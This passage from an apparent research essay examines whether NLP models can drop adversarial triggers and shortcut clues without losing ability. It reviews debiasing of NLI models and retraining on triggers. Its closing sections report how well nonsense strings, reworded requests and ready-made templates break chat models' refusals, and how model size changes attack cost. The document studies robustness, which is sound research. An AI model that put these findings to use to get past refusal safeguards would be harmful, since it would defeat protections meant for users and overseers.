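Retraining could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could remove the directions that universal perturbations use from both the training and the test images, then train a new network on what remains. For comparison, they could train a second network after removing an equal number of other directions that account for as much of the variation between images. Neither network would be adversarially trained, so the constraints of that training could not explain a difference in accuracy. If the first network did clearly worse than the second, the directions must have carried information about the classes that the rest of the image could not replace. If it did just as well, the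 original networks relied on those directions but did not need them to be accurate.

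## Whether language models can lose their triggers and keep their abilities

Text triggers fall into three groups that should differ in how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring them. Words like "nobody" work as triggers because of the habits of a dataset's writers, so a model that ignores them should lose accuracy only on sentences by those writers. For strings with no known meaning, the feature view predicts some loss and the bug view predicts almost none. Strings that switch off a chat model's refusals are harder to classify, because refusing harmful requests doesn't make a model more accurate at ordinary tasks.

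### Training models to ignore giveaway clues

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) planted an artifact of known strength in MultiNLI. They put "0", "1" or "2" in front of every hypothesis, and in 80% of the training pairs the digit matched the correct label. They then tried to stop a model from using the digit:

1. Train a simple model that sees only the digit.
2. Train the main model jointly with the simple one, multiplying the probabilities that the two models give to each label.
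3. Discard the simple model and test the main model alone.

In symbols, the combined probability of label c during training is

$$\hat p_c \;\propto\; p_c\, b_c$$

where p comes from the main model and b from the simple one. When the digit is right, the combined answer is already mostly correct, so training does little to make the main model respond to the digit. A refined version also learns how much weight to give the simple model on each input, with a penalty that keeps this weight from shrinking to nothing.

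| Training | Test with informative digits | Test with random digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5% | 69.4% |
| Multiplied probabilities | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| Refined version | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary, with random digits in training | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The refined version lost 8.8 points on the first test and gained 7.4 on the second. The digit is a useful feature of this dataset by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, but it has nothing to do with whether one sentence follows from another, and the model that ignored it judged this better. A model can therefore lose accuracy on the original test set because it stopped using a feature that was useful there, without losing an ability.

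For real artifacts, the usual challenge set is HANS, the pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Guessing scores 50% on HANS. Clark and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, to ignore overlap. They also trained a version of the question-answering model BiDAF not to pick sentences just because they share words with the question. The challenge set for BiDAF adds distracting sentences to the passages, and its scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

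| Model | Training | Original test | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| BERT | Less weight on pairs that overlap alone can solve | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| BERT | Multiplied probabilities | 83.0% | 67.9% |
| BiDAF | Ordinary | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| BiDAF | Multiplied probabilities | 78.6 | 47.2 |
| BiDAF | Refined version | 75.9 | 51.8 |

(The researchers chose the refined version's penalty using the challenge sets themselves, which flatters its results.)

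A loss on the original test and a gain on the challenge set is the pattern we'd expect. Clark and colleagues say the loss occurs because the clues help on the original data. They also point out that their method in effect reduces the training data, because the main model learns little from pairs that the simple model already solves. In the experiment with digits, even the refined version scored 2 points below a model trained with random digits. BERT's loss of about 1 point is smaller than that, so it could come entirely from the method. BiDAF's loss of up to 5 points is more likely to come from losing a useful clue, since a sentence that shares words with a question often contains the answer.

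Gains on HANS also need careful interpretation. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports that multiplying probabilities raised BERT's accuracy on one type of non-entailed pair from 17.8% to 53.5%, but lowered it on entailed pairs of the same type from 99.4% to 85.6%. Some of the gain therefore came from answering "entailment" less often. Accuracy on MultiNLI also fell, from 84.9% to 81.2%.

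A simpler remedy is to add examples that contradict the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI rose to 84.4%. But when they left out entailed pairs with passive premises, BERT got every such pair in HANS wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the remaining pairs, that a passive premise means no entailment.

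### Removing a pattern from ordinary sentences

The direct test of reliance is to remove a clue from ordinary sentences and see whether the model's answer changes. None of these experiments does this, but Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did in *UNMASK*. They used language models to propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, kept ten that predicted a label, and had GPT-4o rewrite sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier relied on a pattern, removing it should have lowered the probability the classifier gave to the associated label.

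BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a successor with more pretraining, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination made the odds of its associated label ten times as high. A pattern can therefore be a strong data feature without the model relying on it. (The rewriting often removed several patterns together, so the test may overstate the effect of each one. In an audit of 100 rewritten pairs, 94 had kept their correct label.)

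Ravuru and Srivastava then trained the models not to use the patterns. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.6 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa, which already scored 74.5% on HANS, gained only 4.1 points. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) likewise reports a gain of up to 13.3% on HANS from new training data, but a gain of only 2.9 points for a large version of RoBERTa.

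In the same test on film reviews, BERT did not rely on any one of the 13 word patterns that could be tested. The rewritten reviews kept their sentiment, so other words still expressed it, and BERT could still depend on sentiment words as a group.

A model can also stop relying on a pattern while continuing to represent it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that models trained to ignore word overlap did better on HANS, yet the overlap was easier to read from their internal activations. When Ravuru and Srivastava deleted the directions that represented the patterns they studied, BERT lost about 15 points on MultiNLI. Comparing two sentences requires information about which words they share, and the shortcut lies in how the model uses that information.

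### Why a useful clue can be cheap to lose

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a simple model of what a classifier loses when it ignores a clue. Each clue points to one of two labels and is right with some probability p, independently of the others. The best classifier adds up the clues, giving each a weight of

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a classifier uses three independent clues: the real evidence, which is right 90% of the time, and two shortcuts, which are each right 80% of the time. Weighting each clue by its log odds gives the evidence 2.2 and each shortcut 1.4, so any two clues that agree outweigh the third. The classifier is therefore right 92.8% of the time. If an attacker makes one shortcut always point to the wrong answer, accuracy falls to 72%, because the other two clues must then both be right.

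If the classifier ignores that shortcut, the real evidence always outweighs the remaining shortcut, and accuracy is 90% with or without the attack. The ignored shortcut was a real feature that the classifier relied on, yet dropping it lowers accuracy by only 2.8 points. A small loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the view that triggers reveal real features.

The loss is much larger when the real evidence is weak. Alavi trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small images with four added marks, each matching the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on similar images, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%.

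Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. Alavi trained a network on bird photographs to ignore the background. Its accuracy on photographs with a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had been counteracting the watermark's effect. In a language experiment, Alavi rewrote MultiNLI training pairs in 12 ways at once, which raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. Methods meant to select the most important rewrites did no better.

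### Current models still benefit from the clues

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on inference problems with all the nouns deleted, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. People cannot judge many of these problems without the nouns, so a model that still does well may be using clues like negation.

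The models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MultiNLI. On ANLI, whose writers had to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. Size made little difference. On MultiNLI, OLMo 3 kept 68% with 7 billion parameters and 70% with 32 billion. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both datasets (43% and 38%), though the researchers gave it only 400 problems from each.

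The models might have remembered MultiNLI from their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 new pairs, with premises from recently written Wikipedia text. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and others avoided the best-known giveaway clues. When the researchers deleted nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. When the researchers instead deleted function words, which include negations, the models did relatively worse on the MultiNLI-style pairs.

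The researchers had not trained these models on inference data for the experiment. The models may have learned from text in general that people often write false statements by negating true ones. If so, the link between "nobody" and contradiction is not purely an accident of SNLI, although the word is still a poor reason to label a sentence pair a contradiction. Adding one such word flipped the answers of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked, but the study does not show that it would flip these models' answers.

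### Retraining on the triggers

Developers can also train a model on the triggers themselves. Verma and Agarwal did this with one-word SNLI triggers such as "nobody" and "cats". They trained ELECTRA-small on 6,000 more pairs, half with a trigger in front of the hypothesis and all with correct labels.

| Correct answer | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
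| Entailment | 90.2% | 88.9% | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.8% | 25.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 92.0% |

Average accuracy without triggers fell by only 1 point, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 pairs. Oddly, the retrained model did better with triggers than without them in all three classes. If the added training pairs matched each trigger with the class it was meant to attack, the model could have learned that "nobody" at the start of a hypothesis means "entailment", which would replace one artifact with its opposite. Putting each trigger in front of pairs from the other classes would show whether this happened, but Verma and Agarwal did not report such a test. They also did not search for new triggers that worked on the retrained model.

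Arockiaraj and colleagues did search for new triggers. They attacked a sentiment classifier, retrained it on reviews containing the triggers they found, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews after adding triggers meant to make it label the reviews positive.

| Training | Without triggers | With newly found triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 82.5% | 3.0% |
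| Original reviews, plus copies of which 60% had triggers | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| Original reviews, plus copies that all had triggers | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Only reviews with triggers | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Even after 100 rounds, a new trigger could make the best classifier misclassify more than half of the reviews. Models can therefore learn to ignore particular triggers with little loss of ability, but they remain vulnerable to new ones.

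Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the weakness came from the dataset, not the model, because retraining on changed data improved both accuracy and robustness, but the evidence for this is thin. Ordinary accuracy rose by about 6 reviews out of 428 in one run and fell by about 4 points in the other two. Since the table covers only negative reviews, a classifier that had only learned to answer "negative" more often would also have improved on both measures.

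The experiment isn't a good test of meaningless triggers either. The triggers that Arockiaraj and colleagues report are mostly words of praise or criticism, such as "vividly thought-provoking captivating". A classifier that ignores these words in a trigger may also give them too little weight in a real review, so we'd expect some loss of accuracy even without a hidden feature. A better test would bar sentiment words from the search, as Wallace and colleagues did when they found "zoning tapping fiennes". It would also measure accuracy on both positive and negative reviews after each round.

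### Triggers that switch off refusals

The word "nobody" predicts a label in SNLI, so a model that ignores it loses some information. But no correct answer in ordinary text depends on a string that stops a chat model from refusing, and developers train models to refuse after the models have learned most of their other abilities. A model could stop responding to the string without losing anything it uses for mathematics or translation.

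Making a chat model more robust could still cause it to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses those above 5, and an attack lowers the score by 2. To keep refusing a dangerous request that scores 6, the model has to refuse everything that scores 4 or more, including a harmless question that scores 4.2. These extra refusals would occur whether the attack exploited a feature or a bug, because harmless and harmful requests have overlapping scores. Lower scores on general benchmarks would be almost as hard to interpret, since further training on any narrow task can damage other abilities.

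The side effects of protecting refusals therefore provide little evidence for or against the feature view. A more informative result would be a model losing one ability that plausibly depends on the same pattern as the trigger and keeping the rest.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) examined what extra safety training protects against. It compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received such training, and measured how often attacks limited to ten attempts got harmful responses across 200 requests.

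| Type of attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | 36% | 67% |
| Requests reworded by another language model | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

The extra training helped against reworded requests but made the model more vulnerable to nonsense strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used natural-language attacks, which the strings do not resemble. If both kinds of attack worked through the same patterns, training against one should have given some protection against the other. The result is some evidence that nonsense strings exploit something different from readable persuasion, but it comes from one pair of models, and the researchers fitted each string to a single request.

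Robustness also changed during the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Nonsense strings always succeeded against the raw model. Their success rate fell to 31% after the model learned to imitate good responses, then rose to 52% after training on preferences between responses and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Meade and colleagues had found that models trained on preferences were more robust, so the type of training alone does not determine robustness. The coverage of the safety training probably matters too. The computation needed to break the safety-trained Qwen model varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request, which Ehghaghi and colleagues think reflects uneven coverage in the training data.

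### Model size and the attacker's effort

Larger models are harder to attack with nonsense strings, but the computation an attack requires overstates the difference. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests.

| Parameters | Computation for nonsense strings (trillions of operations) | Success of nonsense strings | Success of templates |
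|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 94% |

The attacker's search needed 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from model size, because the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and each step takes about 15 times as much computation. The attacker needs only about a third more steps. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is a better sign that larger models resist the attack, although it might be smaller if the attacker had more than ten attempts.

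Model size gave almost no protection against templates, which are written in ordinary language or simple encodings. A larger model can interpret such text at least as well as a smaller one, and greater ability alone does not make it refuse. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters and used no attacks designed to get around a particular defence, so their results are weak evidence of how robust the largest current models are.
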